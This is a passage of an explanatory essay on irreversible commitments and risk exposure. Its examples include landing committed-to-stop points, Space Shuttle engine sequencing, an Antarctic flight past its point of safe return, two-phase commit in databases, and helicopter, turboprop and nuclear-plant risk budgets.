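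The Eindhoven incident is a hard case for this narrower rule. The engines were working normally and the nose was rising by itself, so neither condition applied, and under the rule the first officer should have continued. That would probably have been safe, since the investigators attributed the movements to a disturbance in the air, though they never found its cause. But a fault in the flight controls could have felt the same to him, and the investigators neither blamed him nor endorsed his decision. A narrow rule will sometimes be wrong, but it seems the better choice because tyre failures are much more common than aircraft that cannot fly.

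According to SKYbrary, if an aircraft won't rotate because the crew has set the wrong speeds or too little thrust, promptly adding full thrust may still get it airborne. Many of these cases begin with a loading or setup error, such as a wrong flap setting or incorrect balance. Such errors were the most common reason for late stops after 1993, at 26 percent. A careful check at the gate can catch them.

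The FAA's guide advises crews not to change their minds once they have begun to stop, but it describes one crew that had to. The captain tried to reject the takeoff, but one thrust lever was stuck partway forward and would not return to idle. The aircraft was light and accelerating fast, so he increased thrust on the other engine and took off. The crew shut down the faulty engine during the approach and landed normally.

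### The same decision after landing

A landing crew can go around, adding power and taking off again, until too little runway is left. On 31 July 2008 the pilots of a Hawker 800A landed on a 5,500-foot runway at Owatonna, Minnesota. Trautvetter reports in *FAA Recommends Committed-to-stop Point for Landings* that they tried to go around more than 17 seconds after touchdown and that the accident was fatal.

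An invented example shows why such a late attempt is dangerous. Suppose a jet touches down at 60 m/s (117 knots), 300 metres along a runway of the same 1,676-metre length. To go around, it needs five seconds for the engines to spool up and the spoilers to retract. It then accelerates at 2 m/s² back to 60 m/s and uses another 300 metres to climb to 35 feet.

| | Normal braking, 2 m/s² | Slippery runway, 1 m/s² |
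|---|---|---|
| Can it stop on the runway? | Yes, with 476 m to spare | No, it leaves at 57 knots |
| Last moment to go around | 8 s after touchdown | 10 s after touchdown |
| If it tries to go around at 17 s | Overruns before reaching 35 ft | Leaves the runway at 106 knots, still on the ground |

With normal braking, both fallbacks work for the first eight seconds, so the crew can commit to stopping at any time in that period. On the slippery runway, the crew cannot stop before the end and has only ten seconds in which to go around. A crew that realises this at 17 seconds does best to keep braking, because trying to take off nearly doubles the speed at which the aircraft runs off the end and more than triples its kinetic energy.

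The NTSB recommended a *committed-to-stop point*, after which the crew should not attempt a go-around. It asked the FAA to require manufacturers to include one in the flight manuals of all turbine-powered aircraft, new types and those already in service. It also wanted airlines, charter operators and training schools to include the point in their manuals and training. For the Hawker, it suggested the moment when the crew deploys lift dump, a setting that reduces the wings' lift so that the wheels grip better. Because the crew already takes this action, they don't have to judge distance or count seconds to identify the point.

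Setting the point of no return this early can rule out a go-around that would still work. If the crew in the example deploys lift dump two seconds after touchdown and discovers at six seconds that the runway is slippery, the rule requires them to stay on the ground, and the aircraft runs off the end at 57 knots. This makes it more important to check the runway's condition and length before landing, while going around is still easy.

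The FAA responded with advice but did not make the point mandatory. Its 2017 notice *Committed-to-Stop Point on Landings*, which replaced an earlier one, explains why operators of turbine-powered aircraft should set such a point. The notice belongs to a series that, in the FAA's standard wording, covers matters of "relatively low urgency or impact on safety". Aviation Week's *FAA Asks Airlines For ‘Committed-To-Stop Point’ For Landings* describes it as a response to two NTSB recommendations. NBAA (2017), the American business aviation association, adds that each operator should base the point on its own aircraft and type of operation.

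This leaves operators to calculate the last safe moment to go around, although manufacturers have the test data to do it. For large helicopters, American rules already require the manufacturer to establish a landing decision point.

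## Ordering the steps and shortening the exposure

A committed-to-stop point marks when a landing crew should give up one of its two plans, but it doesn't change the landing itself. Planners can often change the operation by moving steps to the other side of the point of no return, getting newer information to the crew just before that point, deciding in advance what the crew will do if no message comes, or shrinking the irreversible step.

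### Start what can be stopped first

The Space Shuttle lifted off using three main engines and two solid rocket boosters (SRBs). The main engines burned liquid hydrogen and oxygen, and the onboard computers could shut them down by closing valves. The boosters burned solid propellant, which nobody could put out once it was lit. Smithsonian Magazine quotes Bruce Bartolini, a launch team manager: "When those SRBs light, there is no recall." According to the magazine, the boosters supplied 71 percent of the thrust needed for liftoff.

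NASA therefore started the main engines 6.6 seconds before the boosters, while bolts still held the vehicle to the pad. If an engine malfunctioned, the computers shut down all the engines and the vehicle stayed on the pad. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the thrust of the main engines also bent the whole vehicle forward against the bolts, and the delay gave it time to spring back to vertical before they released it.

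NASA's *STS-41D and the First Space Shuttle Launch Pad Abort* lists five launch attempts that the computers stopped after at least one main engine had lit. The last column is calculated from the article's dates.

| Date | Mission | Cause | Days until launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June 1984 | STS-41D | One engine did not ignite | 65 |
| 12 July 1985 | STS-51F | Faulty sensor made a coolant valve seem slow | 17 |
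| 22 March 1993 | STS-55 | Fragment of rubber made an oxygen valve leak | 35 |
| 12 August 1993 | STS-51 | Faulty fuel-flow sensor | 31 |
| 18 August 1994 | STS-68 | Oxidizer turbine too hot | 43 |

The shuttle flew 135 missions, and five other launch attempts ended in a shutdown on the pad after the main engines started, or about one engine start in 28. If the boosters had lit at the same moment as the main engines, those five crews would have been in the air with an engine that was faulty or seemed to be.

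The 1984 shutdown was the first. Discovery's computers started the engines 0.12 seconds apart, in the order three, two, one, according to the NASA reference page *SRB Ignition*. Engines three and two lit, but engine one did not, and the computers shut down the other two with four seconds left in the countdown. The displays then caused some confusion because they showed that the computers had not shut down engine one, which would have been a disaster if it had still been burning with the shuttle on the pad.

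A hydrogen fire too faint to see had also broken out at the tail. If the six astronauts had left the shuttle immediately, they would have run through it. The pad's sprinklers came on, and the crew eventually walked out soaked but unhurt. Stopping on the pad was a fallback, but it had its own dangers, and the sprinklers helped make it work.

Two of the five shutdowns came from bad sensors. A false alarm on the pad delayed the launch by only a few weeks, so NASA could stop for almost any problem. Once the boosters were burning, it could stop for far fewer. When STS-51F finally launched, one of its engines shut down during the climb, and the crew continued to a slightly lower orbit than planned. John Plowden, who managed the engine service team, told Smithsonian that the shuttle would not lift off if it had already lost its redundancy. Airline crews likewise stop a takeoff for more reasons at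 60 knots than at 140.

This ordering helps only with faults that appear in the main engines during the 6.6 seconds before the boosters light. The boosters could not be tested the same way because they could not be shut down once lit. On 28 January 1986, Challenger's main engines reached full thrust normally, but a joint in one of the boosters failed, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch. The launch team could guard against such a fault only by inspecting the boosters beforehand and refusing to launch in doubtful conditions, and that morning was 15°F colder than any previous launch.

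### Refresh the information just before committing

On 7 October 2013 a Boeing 757 of the Royal New Zealand Air Force left Christchurch for Pegasus Field in Antarctica with 130 people on board. It could not carry enough fuel for the round trip, so the crew would have to land in Antarctica after passing the *point of safe return*, the last place from which the aircraft could get home with its reserves intact. The case comes from the Transport Accident Investigation Commission's *RNZAF Boeing 757, NZ7571, landing below published minima* (2014).

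The crew calculated two such points. For the earlier one, they assumed that the cabin would lose pressure and the aircraft would have to fly home at low altitude, where it burns more fuel. For the later one, they assumed a normal return at high altitude.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:16 | The crew receives a new forecast, which meets the criteria for continuing |
| 12:25 | An observer at the airfield reports more low cloud, but the report never reaches the crew |
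| 12:44 | The aircraft passes the earlier point of safe return |
| 12:57 | A report issued at 12:55 arrives, similar to the missing one |
| 13:25 | The aircraft passes the later point of safe return |
| 13:32 | The observer reports that cloud at 300 feet now covers most of the sky |
| 13:45 | That report reaches the crew |

The crew had been careful. They had delayed departure by an hour to watch the trend and asked for reports every 30 minutes instead of every hour. They were worried about fog some distance from the runway and telephoned forecasters in Antarctica and South Carolina several times. Each time, the forecasters said the fog would stay away.

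By 13:45 the crew had nowhere else to land. One nearby airfield took only aircraft on skis, two others had not opened for the season, and the next possible runways were about 2,100 km away. At 14:25 the crew descended to 410 feet, saw nothing and climbed away. They then circled for nearly two hours, waiting for the fog to clear, but it thickened.

The published minimum for the approach was 360 feet, and a crew must not go below the minimum without seeing the runway. On the second attempt, the crew agreed to go down to 100 feet. They saw nothing on the way down, but as the aircraft began to climb, one pilot glimpsed markers about 15 metres to the right. He told the captain, and the crew compared the sighting with photographs from a flight four days earlier. They worked out that the approach path lay left of the runway's centre, probably because the ice had moved over the winter. For the third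 attempt, they shifted their path 15 metres to the right. The co-pilot saw the runway at about 110 feet, and they landed at 16:55 with enough fuel for one more approach. The fog began to clear an hour and a half later.

The flight had gone three and a half hours without a fallback for bad weather at its destination. The plan had allowed for a little over an hour without one, from 13:25 to the expected arrival at 14:37.

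The Transport Accident Investigation Commission concluded that the crew was justified in continuing and that the missing report would probably not have changed their minds. It blamed the air force's weather criteria more than the crew. The air force required a cloud base of at least 2,000 feet, but counted only cloud that covered at least five-eighths of the sky. The 12:16 forecast met this requirement despite scattered cloud at 300 feet, because scattered cloud covers only three- or four-eighths. While planning these flights, the air force had for a time required 5,000 feet for the Boeing, then decided that this was too restrictive. The higher minimum would not have turned this flight back either, because scattered cloud would still not have counted.

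There had also been a warning in 2002, when the crew of an air force Hercules, a military transport, passed its point of safe return with a good forecast but fog 10 km from the airfield. Within an hour, visibility at the airfield fell from 10 km to 400 metres. That crew landed on its second attempt. The air force has since told crews to satisfy themselves that any low cloud or fog near the airfield will not get worse before they arrive.

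The timing of the reports could also have been better. When the aircraft passed its last point of safe return, the newest report was 30 minutes old, and the next one, which showed the change, came seven minutes later. The reports came at set times, but the crew needed one most at about 13:15. If they had called the control tower then, they might have learned that the cloud was already thickening. The tower might also have had no change to report, and the forecasters would probably have repeated that the fog would stay away.

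Another remedy is to move the point of safe return closer to landing. After the incident, the air force let its Hercules aircraft take off heavier, with more fuel, which moved the point from 150–180 minutes before landing to 60–90 minutes. The crew then needs a forecast for a much shorter period. The American C-17, a large military transport, usually reaches its point only 20 to 30 minutes before landing, about when it starts to descend, so its crew can almost rely on current weather observations alone.

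### Decide what silence means

Crews sometimes reach a commit point without the message they were waiting for. Someone has to decide beforehand what they should do then.

In the late 1950s the US Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's nuclear bombers, adopted a rule known as Fail Safe. If radar seemed to show an attack, the bombers could take off at once so that missiles would not hit them on the ground. They then flew towards their targets as far as an agreed point and turned back unless they had received a coded order to go on. The Air Force later called the procedure positive control.

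Under the opposite rule, the bombers would carry on unless somebody recalled them. The two rules give different results only when a message is lost or false.

| | Return unless ordered on | Continue unless stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The message does not arrive | Bombers turn back from a war that has begun | Bombers attack because of a false alarm |
| A false message arrives | Bombers attack because of a false alarm | Bombers turn back from a war that has begun |

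Fail Safe prevents an attack caused by a broken radio but not one caused by a false order, so the order had to be in code. In the novel *Fail-Safe* (1962), an equipment fault sends the attack code to one group of bombers, and the crews follow their training and ignore spoken calls to turn back.

A little algebra shows when each default is better. Let *p* be the probability that the operation should go ahead, *q* the probability that a genuine message gets lost and *r* the probability that a false one arrives. If wrongly stopping costs *S* and wrongly continuing costs *C*, the expected costs are

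return unless ordered on: *p·q·S* + (1 − *p*)·*r·C*

continue unless stopped: (1 − *p*)·*q·C* + *p·r·S*

Lost messages are usually much more common than convincing false ones, so *q* is larger than *r*, and returning is the better default when (1 − *p*)·*C* is greater than *p·S*. For the bombers, most alarms were likely to be false, and a mistaken attack could have started a nuclear war.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one message in 50 gets lost and that one crew in a million receives a false one. Over 99 false alarms, a crew that continues unless stopped would attack by mistake about twice. A crew that returns unless ordered on would have about one chance in 10,000 of doing so. But it would also miss one genuine order in 50, and an enemy who could jam the radios might keep many bombers from arriving, which matters if the bombers are meant to deter an attack.

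An airliner past V1 is the reverse case. Wrongly stopping is usually the costlier mistake, so the crew continues by default.

A default also has to be physically possible. The bombers had to reach the turning point with enough fuel to get home. On the Antarctic flight the default was also to return, since the crew needed a satisfactory forecast before it could go on. Under the criteria, the crew was also to consider the three most recent weather reports, which should show a trend towards the forecast. But the 12:25 report didn't arrive, and the crew passed the earlier point without it. The Transport Accident Investigation Commission noted that a quick look at the crew's weather log should have revealed the gap. A rule that the crew must hold every scheduled report before passing the point would have required someone to check.

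### Make the irreversible step small and quick

Some steps have to come last and cannot be undone, but they can still be small, and databases depend on this. A *transaction* is a group of changes that must either all happen or not happen at all, such as taking $100 from one account and adding it to another. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) sorts the actions in a transaction by what happens if the transaction fails. Some, like writing to a temporary file, don't need undoing. Ordinary database changes can be undone because the system logs them. "Real" actions, such as handing out cash, cannot be undone, and Gray also put the transaction's final commitment in this group.

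Gray described a design by David Reed that makes the commitment about as small as possible. The system writes all the new values provisionally, and each depends on a single commit record. Changing that record makes all the values valid together. Until then, the system can abandon the whole transaction, however large it is. A cash machine should dispense money only after the commitment. If the machine then jams, the bank runs another transaction, which Gray called a compensating transaction, to put the money back in the account.

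A single record is enough on one computer. If the two accounts are at different banks, their computers have to agree, and the usual method is *two-phase commit*. Suppose bank A coordinates the transfer:

1. A sends the details to B.
2. B checks that it can make the change, stores it on disk as pending and locks the account. It replies "yes", or it replies "no" and drops the transfer.
3. If B has replied "yes" and A is also willing, A records the decision to commit and tells B, which makes the change final. Otherwise A tells B to abort.

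B can cancel on its own until it replies "yes". After that it cannot, because A may already have committed. If the next message fails to arrive, B can't determine whether A committed. If B commits, it may add money that never left the other account, and if it aborts, $100 that A has already deducted may disappear.

So B waits, with the account locked, until it hears from A. Waiting is a fallback if the only requirement is that the two banks never disagree, but not if customers must also be able to use their accounts, because A could be down for hours.

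Normally the window is short. If a message takes 10 milliseconds, B waits about 20, one message each way, plus the time A needs to record its decision. *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) describes a version for many participants in which the one that starts the process votes first and waits for four messages in a row, or 40 milliseconds, while the others wait for two. If they all prepare at the same time, nobody has to wait for four messages, and the protocol also saves one round of writing to disk.

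Skeen and Stonebraker (1983) proved in *A Formal Model of Crash Recovery in a Distributed System* that no protocol can remove the window if the network may split and lose messages. Under those conditions, no protocol can guarantee both that the sites never disagree and that no working site ever has to wait.

The proof covers each step of one successful transfer and what each bank would do if the network failed at that moment. Neither may wait, so each must choose using only its own records. Both would abort at the start and both have committed by the end, but each step changes only one bank's records.

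| Network fails after | A alone would | B alone would |
|---|---|---|
| the start | abort | abort |
| step 1 | abort | abort |
| step 2 | abort | commit |
| step 3 | commit | commit |

At some step in the table, one bank must be the first to switch to "commit". The other bank's records did not change in that step, so it would still abort, and the two would disagree. Here that happens after step 2. Another protocol might put the row where they disagree elsewhere, with A switching first, and extra confirmations would add more rows. No such change can remove that row, because both banks would have to switch in the same step. The banks can avoid disagreeing only if they have a third answer, "wait".

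Computer scientists also describe this as a puzzle about two generals who must attack together and can communicate only through messengers whom the enemy may capture. However many messengers they exchange, the general who sends the last one cannot know whether that messenger arrived. Florida State University's lecture notes *Fault Tolerance, 2-Phase Commit* give the result that no protocol with a fixed number of messages is adequate.

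The theorem depends on undelivered messages disappearing without a trace. Skeen and Stonebraker showed that if the network returns every undelivered message to its sender, a protocol can survive a split into two groups without any participant waiting. The sender then knows which messages arrived, which is the information missing in the table. Returning messages is not enough if the network splits into three or more groups, and Skeen and Stonebraker considered lost messages normal, especially over long distances.

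Engineers can also make a long wait much less likely by replacing the single coordinator with several, as Gray and Lamport did. The transaction can then finish as long as a majority of the coordinators are working. If each computer is down 1 percent of the time, a single coordinator blocks transactions 1 percent of the time. With three coordinators that fail independently, two or more are down together only about 0.03 percent of the time. This design takes more messages, and if the network splits, any group that cannot reach a majority of the coordinators still has to wait.

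### When faster or earlier is worse

Shortening an exposure reduces risk only if the chance of failure per second doesn't rise enough to cancel the gain. Halving the time of a crossing increases the risk if it makes the operator more than twice as likely to fail in each second. A helicopter pilot who uses maximum power to climb out of the avoid region spends less time there but puts more load on the engine. NASA started the shuttle's main engines in sequence, which took about a quarter of a second longer than starting them together, to reduce the stress on the vehicle and give the computers time to detect a problem.

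A similar shortcut in databases is unsafe. Writing to disk is slow, so a participant could shorten every transaction's time in the window by voting "yes" with the pending change only in memory. But if that computer then loses power, it loses the record of its vote, and after restarting it may cancel a transaction that all the others have committed. Gray and Lamport's method assumes that a computer keeps its state through a failure, which is why they accept the delay of writing to disk.

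A check can be done too early as well as too late. NASA test-fired Discovery's main engines for 18 seconds on 2 June 1984, more than three weeks before the first launch attempt. The inspection afterwards found a thermal shield coming loose in engine one, which led to replacement work on the pad. Engine one then failed to light on 26 June. NASA doesn't say that the work caused the failure, but a test done before the work could not show whether the engine was still in order afterwards.

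The last check has to be early enough for the result to arrive while the crew can still use it. The weather report issued at 13:32 took 13 minutes to reach the Boeing, although the one before it had taken two. Allowing for a 13-minute delay, the crew would have needed a report issued no later than 13:12 to have it by 13:25, and an earlier one if they wanted time to telephone the forecasters about it.

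## Accepting the exposure that remains: time limits and risk budgets

Better ordering and quicker steps shorten a gap but often leave some of it. Somebody then has to decide whether the rest is small enough to accept. Regulators of helicopters, small passenger aeroplanes and nuclear reactors all use the same sum:

risk = exposure time × failure rate × probability that the failure then ends badly

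Suppose a helicopter spends ten seconds of its takeoff without a fallback for an engine failure. The engine fails on average once in 100,000 hours, and a failure in those seconds would certainly end in a crash. The risk is 10/3,600 × 10⁻⁵ × 1, or about one in 36 million. If the operation has several exposures, the risk budget limits the sum of their risks. Regulators can also divide the budget by the failure rate and the probability that a failure causes a crash to find the longest exposure they will allow.

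### Three classes of helicopter flight

EASA's *GM1 CAT.POL.A.430 & CAT.POL.A.435 Landing*, a page of rules and guidance for aeroplanes and helicopters, describes three helicopter *performance classes*, which differ in what the helicopter can do after its critical engine fails.

| Class | Failure near the ground | Failure en route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lands back undamaged or flies on | Flies on |
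| 2 | May have to make a forced landing | Flies on |
| 3 | Has to make a forced landing | Has to make a forced landing |

Class 1 corresponds to the Category A takeoffs and landings described earlier. In classes 2 and 3, the pilot must normally have somewhere to make a *safe forced landing*, which may damage the helicopter but is not expected to hurt anyone on board or on the ground. An ordinary flight in any class therefore has a fallback throughout.

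A helicopter with more than 19 passenger seats must generally fly in class 1, and one with 10 to 19 seats in class 1 or 2. Smaller helicopters may use any class, but every helicopter using a site in a built-up area with nowhere safe to land must meet class 1. Helidecks (landing platforms at sea) and some hospital sites are exceptions.

Rule CAT.POL.H.305 lets an approved operator fly for short periods without an assured safe forced landing. For example, if an engine fails as a helicopter leaves an oil platform, the helicopter could hit the deck edge or come down in a rough sea. The same approval covers brief passages through the avoid region of the height-velocity diagram. To get it, the operator must assess the risk, modify and maintain the engines as the manufacturer advises, train its crews, report every power loss and install a system that records engine use. Britain has kept the rule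 in the Civil Aviation Authority's *CAT.POL.H.305 Operations without an assured safe forced landing capability*.

In class 2, the exposure must end by 200 feet above the takeoff surface. From there, the helicopter must be able to clear all obstacles on its remaining engine.

### Where the nine seconds come from

The rule itself contains no number of seconds. EASA's guidance explains that its predecessor, the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), agreed on a target of 5×10⁻⁸ per takeoff or landing, which is one in 20 million. The JAA assumed that a turbine engine fails about once in 100,000 hours and that any failure during the exposure ends badly. For a twin, that gives

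(5×10⁻⁸ × 3,600) / (2 × 10⁻⁵) = 9 seconds

A single-engine helicopter gets 18 seconds of exposure because it has only one engine that can fail. A second engine doesn't protect the crew during an exposure in which losing either engine causes a crash, but it does protect them during the rest of the flight.

Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) does set a limit in seconds. Its *Performance Class 2 with exposure operations* (2025) gives the same calculation and starts from the same nine seconds. Operators with data showing a lower engine failure rate may be allowed longer, up to 36 seconds at 0.25 failures per 100,000 hours. They may not use a lower rate, even if their engines achieve one.

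CASA's formula also contains a correction for high power, which CASA sets to 1. That is lenient, because engines run at high power during takeoff. If they failed twice as often during takeoff as they do on average, a twin would meet the target for only four and a half seconds.

Manufacturers' data should also show no more than one sudden power loss per 100,000 engine hours over the latest five years. Regulators may accept up to three if the trend is improving. At three per 100,000 hours, a nine-second exposure carries a risk of 1.5×10⁻⁷, three times the target, so the operator would have to cut the exposure to three seconds to meet it.

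Manufacturers also have some freedom in what they count. A power loss qualifies only if the engine loses more than 30 percent of takeoff power without warning the pilot early enough to act. CAA's *AMC1 CAT.POL.H.305(b) Helicopter operations without an assured safe forced landing capability* gives the same example of a counting method as EASA. Under this method, manufacturers count a failure fully if the engine, its installation or correct maintenance caused it, and by half if investigators examined the engine and found no cause. They leave it out if nobody recovered or examined the engine, or if the operator had misused or badly maintained the engine.

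Suppose a fleet has eight power losses in 500,000 engine hours. The engine caused four, investigators could not explain two, and two helicopters sank in deep water. The official count gives half weight to the unexplained losses and none to the sunken helicopters, so the total is 4 + 1 + 0 = 5, or one per 100,000 hours, but pilots in that fleet lost power 1.6 times per 100,000 hours. Excluding misuse makes sense when judging an engine's design, but excluding lost wreckage is harder to defend, because a helicopter that vanishes at sea is the kind of accident the budget is supposed to limit.

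EASA applies this budget only to takeoff and landing. Over mountains or remote country, an engine failure in a single-engine helicopter may leave nowhere to land, and EASA puts the risk of catastrophe at around 10⁻⁵ per hour. An hour of such flying therefore carries about 200 times the risk allowed for a takeoff. Regulators can still approve these flights, with at most six passenger seats, by comparing them with the alternatives. In remote areas, the operator has to show that travel on the surface would be no safer and that the cost of a twin isn't justified. In high mountains, current twins may be unable to stay airborne on one engine, so replacing a single with a twin may bring no benefit.

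### Five minutes without a landing site

For single-engine turboprop aeroplanes that carry passengers at night or in cloud, the operator adds up the risk of engine failure over the whole flight. For each segment, the operator estimates the probability that an engine failure would lead to a landing with serious injuries or deaths. The CAA's *GM2 SPA.SET-IMC.105(d)(2) SET-IMC operations approval* sets a target of 1.3×10⁻⁶ per flight hour and works through an example, again assuming one engine failure per 100,000 hours. The rows below combine some of the example's 14 segments, and the last column is calculated from the CAA's figures.

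| Part of the flight | Seconds | Probability of a bad landing | Share of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff run and climb to 200 ft | 38 | 1% or less | Almost none |
| 200 to 1,100 ft | 36 | 100% | 4% |
| 1,100 to 10,000 ft | 356 | 50%, falling to 5% | 6% |
| Cruise within reach of a landing site | 5,400 | 5% | 32% |
| Cruise with no landing site in reach | 300 | 100% | 36% |
| Descent to 4,000 ft | 300 | 5% | 2% |
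| Approach, 4,000 to 1,000 ft | 150 | 50% | 9% |
| Approach, 1,000 to 50 ft | 95 | 100% | 11% |
| Landing | 25 | 5% or less | Almost none |

The total is 2.34×10⁻⁶. The flight lasts 6,700 seconds, or 1.86 hours, so the risk per flight hour is 1.26×10⁻⁶, just under the target. (The CAA's table labels this last figure "Risk per flight", which is a mistake.)

The five minutes without a landing site make up about 4.5 percent of the flight but 36 percent of the risk. The 90 minutes with a site in reach contribute nearly as much, because a glide landing in the dark can go wrong too. The last four minutes of the approach add another fifth, because an aeroplane on a normal, shallow approach is then too low to glide to the runway. Pilots could keep that fallback by approaching steeply every time, but this would make ordinary landings harder to fly well.

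The operator calls a stretch with no planned landing site a *risk period*. The rules normally allow a total of 15 minutes of risk periods per flight, but an operator may exceed that if an assessment like this one shows that the route still meets the target. The example flight has three risk periods totalling just over seven minutes, and could add only about 30 seconds before exceeding the target. With the full 15 minutes, its risk would be about 1.9×10⁻⁶ per hour. A flight can therefore be within the time limit but over the risk budget, so an operator would do well to calculate the risk even when the total is under 15 minutes.

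### Why 1.3 in a million?

The target comes from a study that EASA commissioned when European regulators could not agree on whether to allow these flights. *Risk Assessment for European Public Transport Operations using Single Engine Turbine Aircraft* (Bradley, 2007) reports the reasoning of a working group at QinetiQ, a British defence and research company.

The group started with the pilots. British guidance on safety at work puts the limit of tolerable risk for most occupations at about one death per 1,000 workers a year. A pilot flying 500 hours a year would stay within that limit if the fatal accident rate from all causes were 2×10⁻⁶ per hour. The group thought this too ambitious, since the historical rate for such flying was around 7×10⁻⁶, and chose 4×10⁻⁶. At that rate, the pilot has a one in 500 chance of a fatal accident each year, twice the limit.

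It then gave engine failure a third of the total 4×10⁻⁶, or 1.3×10⁻⁶, because engine failures had caused about a third of fatal accidents among light twins in Britain. An Australian study found a share of 39 percent.

The CAA objected to basing the share on an ageing fleet of twins. It pointed out that engine failure gets only about 2.5 percent of the total for large aircraft. By that standard the budget would be 10⁻⁷ per hour, so if an engine fails once in 100,000 hours, only one failure in 100 could end badly. In the worked flight, about one in eight does, so the large-aircraft share would in effect have banned these flights. Bradley answers that the stricter proportion need not suit small aircraft and that the new target would still be a slight improvement on the twins they might replace. That is a reasonable comparison with the existing twins, but it doesn't show that a third is the right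 share for a newly designed service.

### Reactors with a safety system out of service

American nuclear plants have at least two of most safety systems, including the diesel generators that run the cooling pumps if the grid fails. While one generator is under repair, the plant has no spare. If the grid and the other generator failed together, the crew would lose their normal emergency power supply. The plant's licence therefore limits how long it may run in this condition, often to 72 hours. If the crew cannot finish the repair in time, they must shut the reactor down.

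A plant that wants a longer limit can apply to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) with a risk calculation. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.177 uses the extra probability of core damage, meaning serious overheating of the fuel, during one outage:

extra risk = (core damage rate with the system out − normal rate) × length of the outage

The NRC considers a result below 10⁻⁶ small. Between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, it expects the plant to take extra precautions, such as postponing other maintenance. The limits for a large early release of radioactive material are ten times lower.

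Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant's normal core damage rate is 2×10⁻⁵ per year and rises to 8×10⁻⁵ with one generator out.

| Outage | Extra risk |
|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.5×10⁻⁶ |
| 6 days | 1.0×10⁻⁶ |
| 14 days | 2.3×10⁻⁶ |

The plant could justify six days on the numbers alone, and 14 days only with the extra precautions.

Regulatory Guide 1.174 adds a yearly test, because a plant could keep each outage within its limit and still accumulate too much risk over many outages. The guide classes an increase in the core damage rate of less than 10⁻⁶ per year as very small. The NRC will consider an increase of up to 10⁻⁵ per year if the plant's total rate stays below 10⁻⁴ per year, but it normally won't consider a larger one. In the example, one 14-day outage a year would pass this test, but five would not.

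The NRC doesn't rely on the numbers alone. It also considers whether the plant keeps several independent layers of protection and adequate engineering margins. Some plants may now calculate their own time limits based on which equipment is out of service that day, up to a maximum of 30 days. Like CASA's 36 seconds, this cap applies even if the calculation is too optimistic.

Shutting down the reactor is the fallback here, but it has its own risks. The fuel keeps producing heat long after the reaction stops. If the broken system is one that removes this heat, it may be safer to keep running for another day and repair it than to shut down without it.

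### The guesses inside the sum

The seconds in the CAA's example are fairly easy to measure, but the probabilities of a bad landing are mostly judgement. Bradley's group estimated that a trained crew within gliding distance of an airfield would land successfully 99 times in 100 by day. It drew on the record of the Royal Air Force's Tucano trainer, which lost its engine five times in 315,000 hours and landed undamaged on an airfield each time. But five successes in a row would happen about a third of the time even if each attempt had a one-in-five chance of failing. For night, the group multiplied the risk by five, because it found no data that isolated the effect of darkness.

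The result is sensitive to these guesses. If the 5 percent for cruising within reach of a landing site were 5.6 percent, the CAA's example would miss its target. If all the 5 percent estimates were 10 percent, the risk would be 1.7×10⁻⁶ per hour. The CAA's verbal scale puts everything from 1 to 10 percent in one band, "Possible but not likely", so two competent assessors could choose the same band and still disagree on whether the flight may go.

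The failure rate is also uncertain. An earlier QinetiQ review found 3.63 failures per million hours for single-engine turboprops. But Britain's light twin turboprops with the widely used PT6 engines had seven power losses in 80,590 flying hours between 2000 and 2004, or 43 per million engine hours. At the rate regulators assume, there would have been one or two. Private flying with looser maintenance may account for some of the difference, but Bradley was still waiting for the manufacturer's explanation. The worked flight has a risk of about 0.5×10⁻⁶ per hour at the QinetiQ rate and 5.4×10⁻⁶ at the PT6 rate.

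The regulators' main defence is that their other assumptions are pessimistic. The group treated every unsuccessful landing as fatal, and counted a landing as unsuccessful even if it only damaged the aeroplane. Records suggest this leaves a real margin. Bradley found 24 engine failures in one year among Britain's single-engine piston aircraft, 18 of which ended in a landing away from an airfield. One person was seriously injured and nobody died, although these aircraft were slower and probably flew mostly in daylight. The CAA has since given up part of the margin by counting a landing that wrecks the aeroplane as successful if nobody is seriously hurt.

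Single-engine turboprops also had only one fatal accident after a power failure in 6.05 million commercial hours, or about 0.16 per million hours. That rate is far below the target, but it isn't limited to flights at night or in cloud.

CASA also makes a pessimistic choice for helicopters. It doesn't let operators count on luck or exceptional piloting, though both have helped people survive forced landings in terrible places.

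So the sum is more useful for comparing options than for proving that one is safe. It shows reliably that rerouting to halve the time without a landing site helps more than trimming a few seconds from the takeoff. It is not precise enough to confirm that a flight calculated at 1.26 is below 1.3.

### Failures outside the sum

These aviation budgets cover only engine failure. CAA's *GM1 CAT.POL.H.310 & CAT.POL.H.325 Take-off and landing* describes an engine failure during the exposure time as "extremely remote", which is fair when the exposure lasts a few seconds. Other problems are more common, and EASA reports that the main hazard on helidecks is hitting an obstacle through human error.

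Some precautions against engine failure add risks of their own. A pilot leaving a helideck can shorten the exposure by climbing briskly and moving away fast, but if the manoeuvre is too abrupt, the pilot may lose sight of the deck and be unable to land back on it. If the helicopter moves away too slowly, it is more likely to hit the deck edge after an engine failure. The planned clearance from the edge is 15 feet, and simulations show that a one-second delay in reacting can use it all up.

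EASA recommends simple takeoffs that crews can repeat consistently. It also lets the captain change the flight path to deal with a hazard more serious or more likely than engine failure. That seems right, given the risks. Bradley cites a fatal accident rate of 7.8×10⁻⁶ per hour for American commercial helicopters. A flight that uses the whole risk budget at takeoff and again at landing adds 10⁻⁷, about 1 percent of the risk of an hour's flying. Cutting the exposure from nine seconds to six would not be worthwhile if it caused even a few more collisions.

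### Per takeoff, per hour or per year

A risk budget for each takeoff doesn't limit the number of takeoffs, so small exposures add up. Suppose a pilot makes 3,000 short flights a year between oil platforms and uses the full 5×10⁻⁸ budget at each takeoff and each landing. The yearly risk is 3×10⁻⁴, or about one in 3,300. That is nearly a third of the British guideline for workers, before counting any other cause of death. Checking engine data every year catches a worsening failure rate but not the added risk from more flights.

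A budget per flight hour has a different weakness. Here is the CAA's flight again with only the length of the covered cruise changed.

| Cruise within reach of a landing site | Risk per flight | Risk per flight hour | Meets the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1.8×10⁻⁶ | 2.1×10⁻⁶ | No |
| 90 minutes | 2.3×10⁻⁶ | 1.3×10⁻⁶ | Just |
| 150 minutes | 2.8×10⁻⁶ | 1.0×10⁻⁶ | Yes |

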